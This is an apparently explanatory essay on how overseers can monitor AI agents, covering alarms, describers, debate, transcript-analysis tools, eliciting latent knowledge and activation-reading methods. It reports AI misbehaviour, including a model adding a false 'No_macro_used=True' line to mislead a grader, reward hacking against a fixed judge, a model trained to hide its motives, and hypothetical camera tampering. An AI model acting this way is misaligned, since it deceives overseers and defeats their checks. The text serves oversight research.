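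Hong's team was also developing a display of this kind, called AirPix, but it was not ready for Daytona. AirPix blew air through 135 small holes to form a map that the driver could feel, and NFB's *Why Shouldn’t the Blind Drive?* presents it as a way for drivers to make their own decisions about turning, slowing down and stopping. In early tests, however, people took two to five seconds to understand even simple patterns, whereas drivers' steering lagged behind the gloves' cues by less than half a second. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels about 5 metres during that lag and 22 to 56 metres in the time it took to read AirPix.

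Informing cues are also limited by what the sensors detect. If the sensors miss a box, AirPix shows a clear road and the planner steers straight ahead, so the driver has no reason to object to either. An informing cue lets the overseer dispute a decision, but the overseer needs a second source to dispute the facts behind it. The sound of the tyres was such a source, which made it more useful than the little information it carried would suggest.

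Instructing cues make most sense when there is no time to think. Someone overseeing a document, or most work by AI agents, can usually spare five seconds. Even passengers who don't have to drive may want to know what is happening. *Beyond Vision* (Li and Zhao, 2026) studies how sounds and other nonvisual signals could help blind passengers understand an automated car's surroundings and behaviour.

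### What one bit is worth

A small calculation shows how much a narrow channel can achieve and how easily it can fail. Suppose a machine part has a 5% chance of being stuck. If the overseer lets the machine run with a stuck part, the loss is 100. If the overseer shuts it down needlessly, the loss is 10. Stopping a faulty machine or running a sound one causes no loss.

| What the overseer receives | Best policy | Expected cost |
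|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keep running | 5 |
| A rich report that omits the part | Keep running | 5 |
| A one-bit alarm, right 95% of the time in each state | Stop if it sounds | 0.725 |
| One bit showing the command sent to the part | Keep running | 5 |

With no information, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 from running and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 from stopping, so it is better to run. If nothing in the rich report bears on the part, then even at forty pages it leaves the chance of a fault at 5% and the best policy's expected loss at 5.

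The alarm misses a fault with probability 0.05 × 0.05, which adds 0.25 to the expected cost, and it sounds for a healthy machine with probability 0.95 × 0.05, which adds 0.475. The total of 0.725 is about a seventh of the original cost. Half of the alarms are false because healthy machines are much more common, but it is still right to obey them, since stopping has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of a fault exceeds one in eleven. Even an alarm that was right only 70% of the time for both faulty and healthy machines would be slightly better than none.

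Now suppose the bit shows whether the controller has sent the command to close, instead of the part's measured position. The lamp then shows "closed" whether the part closes or sticks. It is right 95% of the time, which sounds as good as the alarm, but it is wrong every time the part sticks, so the cost returns to 5.

Such a lamp can also make a good instrument beside it useless. A thermometer that detects a stuck part as reliably as the alarm would, on its own, cut the cost to 0.725. But suppose the operator also has the lamp, and wrongly believes that it is equally reliable and independent of the thermometer. When the lamp shows "closed", the operator lowers the estimated chance of a fault from 5% to about 0.3%. If the thermometer then gives a warning, the estimate returns to only 5%, which is below the one-in-eleven threshold for stopping the machine, so the operator lets it run. The operator's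 arithmetic is correct at every step, but the thermometer's warning no longer changes the decision.

### Three Mile Island

Something very similar happened on 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission that investigated the accident traced it to a mixture of mechanical, human and institutional failures, one of which involved a lamp.

Just after four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let it out, as it should. Within seconds the reactor shut itself down and the pressure fell. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping. A light in the control room showed that the power used to open the valve was off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had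 shut.

The plant had installed that light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. Its designers had therefore foreseen the right fault, but the light showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

The operators had other evidence that the valve was open. An emergency procedure gave a temperature of 200°F in the pipe beyond the valve as a sign that it was open, and recorders show that the pipe reached 285°F. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, discounted the heat because the pipe normally ran hot from a small leak and because he knew the valve had just opened. Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled high water in the containment building's sump, where the escaping coolant was collecting, but the operators did not connect this with the valve either.

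The operators also misjudged the amount of water in the system because they relied on a second proxy, the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the coolant under pressure. As the coolant began to boil, steam in the reactor pushed water into this tank, so the level rose while the system was losing water. The operators had been trained to keep the tank from filling completely, so they cut the emergency pumps from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The valve leaked for two hours and 22 minutes, until somebody closed a backup valve. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and much of the fuel would be severely damaged. The Commission concluded that the accident would have remained a minor inconvenience if the operators had known the valve was leaking, or had left the pumps alone.

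More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind. One operator, Craig Faust, told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." Some relevant indicators were on the back of the control panel.

Advocates of narrow channels see both of the faults they warn about in the control room, which showed a great deal that the operators did not need and failed to show the position of one valve. A lamp connected to a position sensor might have prevented the accident. But better displays would not have fixed every problem. The operators had never been specifically trained in the danger of boiling in the core, and the written procedure for a stuck valve did not explain that leaving the backup valve open would drain the coolant.

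### The variable nobody thought of

Defenders of the raw signal object that the designer of a narrow channel must know in advance what will matter. Some of the other gaps at Three Mile Island were failures of this kind. Several instruments went off their scales because nobody had designed them to follow an accident. Regulators had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system, although a 1974 safety study had shown that small ones were much more likely. The simulator used to train the operators could not reproduce what they faced. Standard oximeters have a gap too, because they register haemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide as haemoglobin carrying oxygen, so the tone can be reassuring when a patient has carbon monoxide poisoning.

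The problem is worse for an overseer of AI agents than for the operator of one machine. A reactor's designers can list its valves, but an agent that can operate any program on a computer can go wrong in ways that depend on the program, the request and the agent's own misunderstanding. Unlike a valve, the agent may also be able to influence the display that reports on it. A list of everything the agent changed would reveal more unforeseen errors than a report on the footer, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a change.

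Designers reply that a channel can have layers. The top layer carries the few variables that usually matter, a second gives details on request, and the raw signal remains available underneath. Screen-reader users already work this way when they skim the headings, read a paragraph, and then check a suspicious word letter by letter. Blind readers could go further with the Optacon, sold from 1971 to 1996. The reader moved a small camera along a printed line and felt the shapes of the letters through 144 vibrating pins under one fingertip. It was slow, but it could convey typefaces, drawings and unusual layouts that no transcriber had described. Three Mile Island had a raw layer by accident, because the reactor's supplier had never removed a data recorder it installed for the plant's start-up. Investigators later learned a great deal from that recorder.

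Layers answer the objection only if something prompts the overseer to look beneath the top one. In the example of the machine with the 95% alarm, if inspecting the raw signal would reveal the truth with certainty, an inspection is worth up to 5 after an alarm, because it avoids needless shutdowns, but less than 0.3 after silence, because a fault is so unlikely. If the effort of each inspection is equivalent to 1 on the same scale, the overseer should inspect only when the alarm sounds.

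That reasoning assumes that the alarm covers the fault. If it doesn't, silence carries no information, and the inspection is still worth 5. The overseer can't tell from the silence which situation applies, so they have to inspect some jobs even when nothing seems wrong. Checking one job in twenty at random would give the overseer a 5% chance of discovering an unforeseen error that happens once. If the agent repeated the error on every job, the overseer would discover it after about twenty jobs on average, provided that they recognised it in the raw signal.

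## The case for an intelligent describer that answers questions

An overseer who cannot perceive a domain can ask somebody who can. A blind person who wants to know whether a footer looks right might ask a sighted colleague, "Is the page number centred?", then "Does anything overlap it?", then "Does anything else on the page look odd?" Nobody has to plan these questions, because the blind person can base each question on the previous answer.

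People who favour this channel think it avoids the main drawbacks of raw signals and narrow displays. The describer takes in the whole scene, so the overseer doesn't have to decode it. The overseer chooses what to hear about, so no designer has to predict it. In the notation introduced earlier, the observation now depends on the overseer's question *q* as well as on the state:

o = O(s, q)

With twenty yes-or-no questions, an overseer can in principle distinguish more than a million states, but only if the answers are correct and the overseer knows what to ask.

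### From volunteers to multimodal models

Blind people have used description services for more than a decade. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history. VizWiz let people send a photo and a question to sighted volunteers, who often answered late and could not follow up. Be My Eyes and Aira then connected users to sighted assistants over live video. Apps such as Seeing AI replaced the human with automatic captions, which were always available but poor. In an earlier study by the same group, only 32% of 316 captions matched how a person would have described the scene.

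Multimodal large language models, which accept images as well as text, improved the descriptions and let users ask questions about them. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks and collected 551 diary entries. The opening descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, up from 1.96 in the earlier study. People asked follow-up questions in 68% of entries. The model answered 22% of these questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 11%.

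The wrong answers were often confabulations, meaning fluent, specific statements that are false. The app might read a 100 mg medicine label as 200 mg, and it made up cooking times for recipes. Users still rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5.

GPT-4o is now old, and current models probably make fewer mistakes. But the pattern of its mistakes is a problem for advocates of letting users ask questions. The model did very well when it chose what to mention and much worse when users chose, because they tended to ask about small details and exact wording. If errors were independent, a user who asked three questions would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of getting no false answers.

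### Finding a stain on a blanket

A describer may also have to help the overseer get a better view. For *(Computer) Vision in Action*, Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026) filmed a blind woman they call Laura, who had spilled something on her bed and wanted to know whether it had stained the blanket. She first tried ChatGPT's voice mode with the phone's camera on, then called a Be My Eyes volunteer, referred to as Morgan.

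Laura pointed the camera at part of the bed and asked ChatGPT what it could see. It replied that the area looked clean and added, "I think you're good to go." She moved the camera, pushed some clothes aside, asked again and held still for the answer. She did this four times. ChatGPT never suggested another angle or asked where the liquid had landed, and it never found the stain.

Morgan couldn't see a stain at first either, but she asked Laura to back up and put a hand on the blanket. Then she had Laura touch the camera and place the hand directly beneath it, so that Laura's sense of where her hand was matched what Morgan saw on the screen. Morgan told her to move the hand to the right, then said, "right there". Laura scratched at the spot and said "yeah?", and Morgan confirmed it.

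People repair or prevent misunderstandings through exchanges like that last one. Laura's scratching showed Morgan which spot Laura thought she meant, and Morgan could have corrected her if it was the wrong one. Morgan also broke off her sentences when Laura's hand came into view. ChatGPT could speak only after Laura had spoken, so it couldn't react to anything the camera showed in between.

The comparison involves one woman, one blanket and one version of one product, and Morgan had the advantage of going second, after Laura had cleared some of the clothes. Rudaz and colleagues present it as an illustration, and a voice agent that watched the video continuously might behave differently. Still, the failure is easy to recognise. "It looks clean" described only the part of the blanket in view, and Laura needed to hear that the view wasn't good enough to tell.

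### Summaries of summaries

Describers can also help an overseer whose problem is length. In 2021 a team at OpenAI wanted to train GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, but could not afford to have people read a novel every time they judged a summary. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, describe their solution:

1. A program cuts the book into short passages.
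2. The model summarises each passage, with summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The program joins about a dozen of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
4. The process repeats until one summary covers the book.
5. At each level, people compare pairs of candidate summaries with the short text the model was summarising, and their choices train the model.

Nobody has to judge more than a few pages. Collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much. A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can also trace it through the levels to the original passage.

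The method assumes that people can judge the parts of a task separately. But in a detective story, a muddy boot in chapter two may matter only because of chapter thirty, which whoever summarises chapter two has not seen. More details are also lost with each round of summarising. If each of four rounds keeps a given detail nine times in ten, the detail reaches the final summary about two times in three. The model's summaries matched the quality of human ones for about 5% of books and often left out important details. Readers can't find an omitted detail by tracing the summary's statements back to their sources.

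Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need this method for novels. But long-running agents still compress their history when they run out of context, and they hand work to sub-agents that report in summary.

### Critiques

An overseer can ask another model what is wrong with the work. Confirming a flaw may take seconds even when finding it would take expertise and hours of reading. In the 40-row invoice, a model that flagged an extra digit in row 23 would save a screen-reader user from listening to every price.

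Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when this works. A strong model proposed solutions to programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. In one condition, the judge heard only the proposer's defence of its solution. In the other, it also heard from a critic, another copy of the strong model, which could agree or disagree. The critic improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100 for three pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Almost all of it came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement.

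The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic, and treated its opinion as testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that an overseer who receives a critique may stop checking the work, which is dangerous because critics sometimes invent flaws.

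### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a weaker judge, a person or another model, picks the winner. During training, the winner receives the reward. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem, because each debater has a reason to find the weakest point in the other's case and narrow the dispute to something the judge can settle, such as a single line in a long proof.

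The proposal assumes that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. It also assumes that the flaw in a false argument can be isolated in a form the judge understands, that the debaters really compete, and that the judge has no consistent bias they could exploit. The flaw would be harder to isolate if the argument spread its error over hundreds of plausible steps.

The best evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 507 people pairs of statements about obscure scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life or supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Participants picked the statement they thought was true, read an exchange in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides or only one, and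 picked again. The researchers also used AI models as judges.

| Judge | What the judge read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One expert arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
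| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for individual people is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because debate took them from below the 50% expected from guessing to somewhat above it. The people who read debates also started ten points below those who read a single expert, which gave them more room to improve. The two groups finished nine points apart. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's large drop were significant, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly missed significance. Counting people's votes improved their results, but having them discuss the debate afterwards did not.

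Debate may be more useful in training than in single decisions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge stayed fixed during training, and models trained against a fixed judge tend to learn to fool it. When the judge saw only the solutions, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge's approval rose. When the judge also read critiques from a critic that earned whatever reward the solver lost, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

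In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which sometimes kept the critic from explaining a real flaw properly.

Some judges may do better when the models cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work step by step from disagreement towards consensus. Compared with debate, this format raised the accuracy of the weakest judges by 6.3% on average and lowered that of stronger judges by about 3%. The weak judges apparently found a consensus easier to check than a debate, but a consensus is little help if both models make the same mistake.

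### Questioning a describer that wants to persuade

A blind person who questions an app relies on one describer, with no opponent to challenge its answers. Scalable oversight researchers call this arrangement consultancy when the describer argues for an assigned answer, and they mostly use it as the baseline that debate should beat.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that researchers should not compare protocols by the judge's accuracy. Today's models are usually truthful, so a judge who believed everything would be very accurate without overseeing anything. They propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth than by lying:

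agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that one. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A judge who always believes the model scores zero because both probabilities are 1.

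In the trial, GPT-4o mini judged answers to 100 school mathematics questions. This version of the score was twice the gap between the probabilities the judge gave to true and false answers, so a perfect score was 2. The judge scored about 1.4 with debate, 1.24 with no argument, and 1.23 after reading a single one-sided argument. When it could question the model, it scored between 0.28 and 0.37, which means it believed true answers only 14 to 18 percentage points more than false ones.

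In this trial, letting the judge ask questions made it much easier to mislead. The judge was a small model and the questions were simple, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people. But *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites earlier experiments with human judges in which many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A describer with no stake in the answer should do better. An agent describing its own work has a stake if training has rewarded it for gaining approval, so its overseer would do well to question someone else.

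### How large a gap an overseer can bridge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the system pulls ahead of its overseer. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" who tries to get past the Guard, and had AI models of varying ability play both roles. They then rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

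p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the scores of the Guard and the Houdini at that particular game. A Guard who is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

The study distinguished skill at a game from general ability, which it measured with a public ranking of chatbots. The hypothesis was that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, then levels off once play is perfect. The slope of the rise differed between games. More capable models were better at judging debates but no better at winning them, which is encouraging for debate. In another game, one model, the Houdini, hid a malicious function in a program and another, the Guard, had to spot it. Greater general ability helped the Houdini more, mostly because stronger models more often wrote a malicious function that worked, not because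 they hid it better.

Engels and colleagues also calculated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the calculated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden functions and 9.4% in a simulated escape from a laboratory.

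The study's method is more useful than any of its four percentages. Debate's figure is less reassuring than it looks because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. The players were also instructed to deceive, so they may be a poor imitation of a model that deceives for its own reasons.

### Describing what an agent did

Overseers already use describers to read AI agents' transcripts, which record every message and action. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026), a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, turns a transcript into a report. An analyst first defines categories of activity for a type of task. The software then extracts recorded events, such as messages from the human operator, and language models label each stretch of the run with one of the categories. The report shows the events and labels on a timeline,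 and a reviewer can click on any label to read the passage behind it.

They demonstrate it on an agent that had to produce a machine-learning paper. The run came to almost 13 million tokens (pieces of words), which would take a person several hundred hours to read, and 79 sub-agents produced 89% of them. The report showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sign of a sustained attempt to come up with hypotheses, which a reader might not have been able to tell from the finished paper.

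Other tools start from the reviewer's question. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, turns a loose description of a behaviour, such as flattering the user, into explicit criteria that a model can apply to many transcripts (Schwettmann, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, 2025). Reviewers can also search without a language model. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends counting messages and failures, and searching for strings such as error messages or the word "hack".

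Pilditch and colleagues warn that careless use of such tools could replace "unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". Links to the source reduce that risk for anything the report mentions. But the tool's standard labels for sub-agents describe the instructions each one received, which may differ from what the sub-agent did. If sub-agents did most of the work in a run, a reader who relies on these labels takes much of that run on trust.

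### The question nobody asked

Whoever writes a summary decides what to mention, and an overseer can ask only about something they already suspect. Laura knew to look for a stain because she had spilled the liquid herself. Someone who did not know that an agent had printed a page number across a logo would have no reason to ask about the logo. Likewise, if an agent made up its results while drafting a paper, whoever wrote the report might label that work "writing" unless somebody had thought to check for made-up results.

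An obvious remedy is to ask an open question, such as "What did the agent decide that I should know about?" Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well models answer it. They collected 100 real programming sessions in which the user eventually objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data while tidying up. They cut off each transcript just before the objection, then had eight models identify the decision the user needed to check and the evidence for it. When the models read the plain transcript, none scored above 0.59 out of 1 on any of the three measures used. When a program first arranged the transcript into linked requests, actions and responses, the highest score was 0.61.

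They also planted 500 changes in working software. Each change contradicted the software's documentation but passed the existing tests. For example, a change might replace exact matching with approximate matching in a scoring program, which would alter what every score means. These were also hard for models, which again usually did better when the evidence was organised.

An open question draws out some of what the overseer didn't know to ask about, but a lot stays hidden. The real sessions may make the models look better than they are, since they include only decisions that a user eventually noticed.

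### Opponents and random checks

Defenders of describers reply that the overseer can assign another describer to find omissions. Rewarding this critic for identifying important information missing from the summary gives it an incentive to raise questions the overseer would never think of. Comparing several independent descriptions may also expose errors. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that even one independent critique can be useful. The critic still needs access to the source and information about what the overseer cares about. Without information that the user wanted to keep the saved data, a critic has no more reason than the agent had to mention its deletion.

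Another reply is to inspect the source at random. Zhang and colleagues work out when a person's checks justify accepting a claim from a much more capable model. Their example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet *J* requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict has at least a 1/*J* chance of failing, however cleverly the model argues. The model's answers to clarifying questions can guide the organiser's later checks, but they don't count as evidence, because the model might answer equally well whether the claim was true or false.

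As with random checks of whole jobs, rare errors are hard to catch. If four of the invoice's 40 prices are wrong, the overseer must check 21 at random to have at least a 95% chance of finding an error. If only one is wrong, the overseer must check 38.

The checker also makes mistakes. Suppose a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and rejects the invoice as soon as any check appears to fail. With 21 checks, they would accept a perfect invoice only about 65% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that each added check guards against false claims but also makes it more likely that a true claim is rejected. Rechecking each apparent failure would prevent most of these wrongful rejections.

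An overseer can inspect the source at random only if they can reach it without going through the describer. Someone reviewing a long transcript can open any page and read it. A blind user checking an app's description of a photograph needs help from someone else who can see the photograph. If an agent works on something nobody can follow, its overseer may have nothing else to inspect but the agent's internals.

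## The case for reading the AI's internal states

When nobody can follow an agent's work, the agent may hold the best record of it. An agent putting a page number in a footer has to keep track of what is on the page and what it has just done, and it does this in its activations. Some AI safety researchers would therefore read the activations instead of relying on the agent's reports. The agent may write "done" whether or not the number is centred, but its activations may differ between the two cases.

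This approach can only reveal what the AI represents. The agent that wrongly reported that Word had no option for custom margins may have failed to find it. If so, its activations probably contained the same mistake, and even a perfect reading of them would have repeated it. Reading internal states is most useful when the AI has information that it doesn't pass on.

### The vault and the tampered camera

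Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It chooses its actions as follows:

1. A camera films the vault.
2. A trained model, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
3. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
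4. A search procedure goes through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video should look best.

Many of these sequences are too complicated to follow, so people can judge only the video. The video looks equally good whether the diamond is on its pedestal or a thief has put a picture of it in front of the lens. If tampering with the camera is the easier way to get a good video, the search may select it.

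More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than a capable AI can defeat them. They point out that the predictor must somehow account for tampering to forecast what a tampered camera will show, so the information is already inside the AI. They want to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked.

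### Two reporters with the same answers

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use scenes so simple that people are sure what happened, and reward it for matching their answers. Two very different reporters would score perfectly. A *direct translator* finds the diamond's location in the predictor's internal state and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that. Both give the same answers in training because people are right about the simple scenes. But if the diamond has been stolen and the camera is showing a picture of it, the direct translator says the diamond is gone and the human simulator says it is safe.

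Human errors in the training data make matters worse, because a human simulator reproduces them and a direct translator doesn't. An overseer who ends up with a human simulator has gained nothing, since the search can still do well by fooling the camera. (The same incentive arises when people's ratings of appearances become training data.)

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the direct translator and describe how each might fail. Developers could reward simplicity, since simulating a person seems more complicated than looking up a fact. But if the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, translating atoms into "diamond" may be more complicated than simulating a person. Developers could instead favour reporters that use only the early part of the predictor's computation, before it has computed what the camera will show. But if a thief rigs the camera first and will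 steal the diamond only if nobody can notice, the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes where the diamond is.

A later proposal, which received an honourable mention in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. It rewards a reporter for answering differently in the two worlds. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, because a person would see the same images. But a reporter might also earn the reward by varying its answers with some irrelevant hidden fact.

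These failures are thought experiments. Christiano and colleagues are looking for a method that works in the worst case, so the methods they reject may still work on actual models.

### Turning activations into text and back

People can't label an activation with its true meaning, which makes it hard to train a translator on correct examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that doesn't need such labels. They score a description by how well another model can use it to recover the original activation:

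1. The target, which is the model under study, reads some text. Software copies its activation *h*, a long list of numbers, from one position in the text and one layer of the network.
2. A modified copy of the target, the verbaliser, receives *h* in place of a word and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Another modified copy, the reconstructor, receives only *z* and tries to reproduce *h*.
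4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors.

If *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's output, the quantity that training reduces is

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where the double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers.

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input, so the team gives both copies a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and describes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbaliser learns to produce this description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

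At this stage the verbaliser resembles the human simulator, since it is learning what an outside reader would guess from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. But the main stage of training rewards the verbaliser for going beyond these guesses and mentioning anything else in the activation that helps to reconstruct it.

### What the reconstruction score measures

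The researchers report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after training. It rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor.

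A description can score highly and still omit what the overseer needs. Suppose activations varied only with the document's topic (variance 9) and, independently, with whether its footer is centred (variance 1). A description that conveyed the topic perfectly but left out the footer would score 0.9, while one that conveyed only whether the footer is centred would score 0.1, even if that was all the overseer wanted to know.

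Good reconstruction also does not guarantee that the sentences are true, because the reconstructor may be able to decode a false one. For a passage about Korean royal records, a description that names the wrong chronicle may still lead the reconstructor to roughly the right activation. The two copies could also develop a private code, in which a phrase about recipes stands for something unrelated.

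The score is also hard to compare between models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions contained information that the activations should hold, such as facts about a user that a reader could infer from the conversation. The verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 did best on four of the five tests, although its reconstruction score was lower than those for two smaller models. Within each model, test results improved as the reconstruction score rose, but sometimes only slightly, as when the Opus 4.6 verbaliser improved from 83% to 86% on one test.

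### The calculator and the macro

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions said that users couldn't see the tool's output, and that it must report results accurately. It answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

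The descriptions suggested that the model worked out 491 before it used the tool and then went back to that answer. References to deception appeared only as it wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. They checked the explanation with a separate technique that traces how parts of the network influence each other. They found a signal for "ends in 91" that was already present while the model read the question and that outweighed a signal for "ends in 92" from the tool.

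A user who received the right answer would have no reason to investigate. But anyone who compared the tool's log with the answer would have noticed the discrepancy without reading any activations. The descriptions added a likely cause, which helps developers decide what to fix.

In another case, during training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are shorthand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The descriptions of its internal states mentioned a grader and treated the line as a way to mislead the grader, though the model wrote nothing about doing so. Without those descriptions, a programmer could see that the line was false but would have to guess whether it was a mistake or a trick.

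Some evidence suggests that such descriptions capture what drives a model's behaviour. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the verbaliser's description to say that even numbers were penalised, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers more often. But the effect depended on small details of the set-up, and the original behaviour did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

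The descriptions can also reveal things that nobody thought to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, as if the user's "real" language were Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had been left in the original language.

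### False details and private codes

The verbaliser also makes things up. When the target was given the beginning of a poem about a carrot, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check many of the verbaliser's claims against the passages they described. Claims were more often true when they were about general themes rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at neighbouring positions in the text. On average, deleting a true claim damaged reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to show whether any single claim was true.

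The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved, which is the clearest evidence that the reconstruction score doesn't measure truth. That rate covers only claims about the text, which people can check. They can't check a description that says the model suspects it is being tested, so the error rate for such claims could be higher or lower.

An overseer usually cares about details, and a description might be reliably right that the agent is working on a footer but wrong about whether the number is centred. GPT-4o had a similar weakness when it described photographs for blind people.

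The researchers tested for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. These changes should disrupt a code that depended on particular words or their order. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, and the drop in quality didn't grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences worsened reconstruction more, but it also removed ordinary information.

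In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose, so an overseer who watched only the score would have seen progress. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further optimisation would probably produce a code even with the warm start.

### Looking for a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested the method in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented academic paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the reward models that score outputs in RLHF. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide this. An AI agent acting as the auditor had to discover the motive that connected the model's odd habits.

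According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time when they could read descriptions of the model's activations. Without the descriptions, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining internals. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then saw that the descriptions of its activations during the reply mentioned known biases of reward models.

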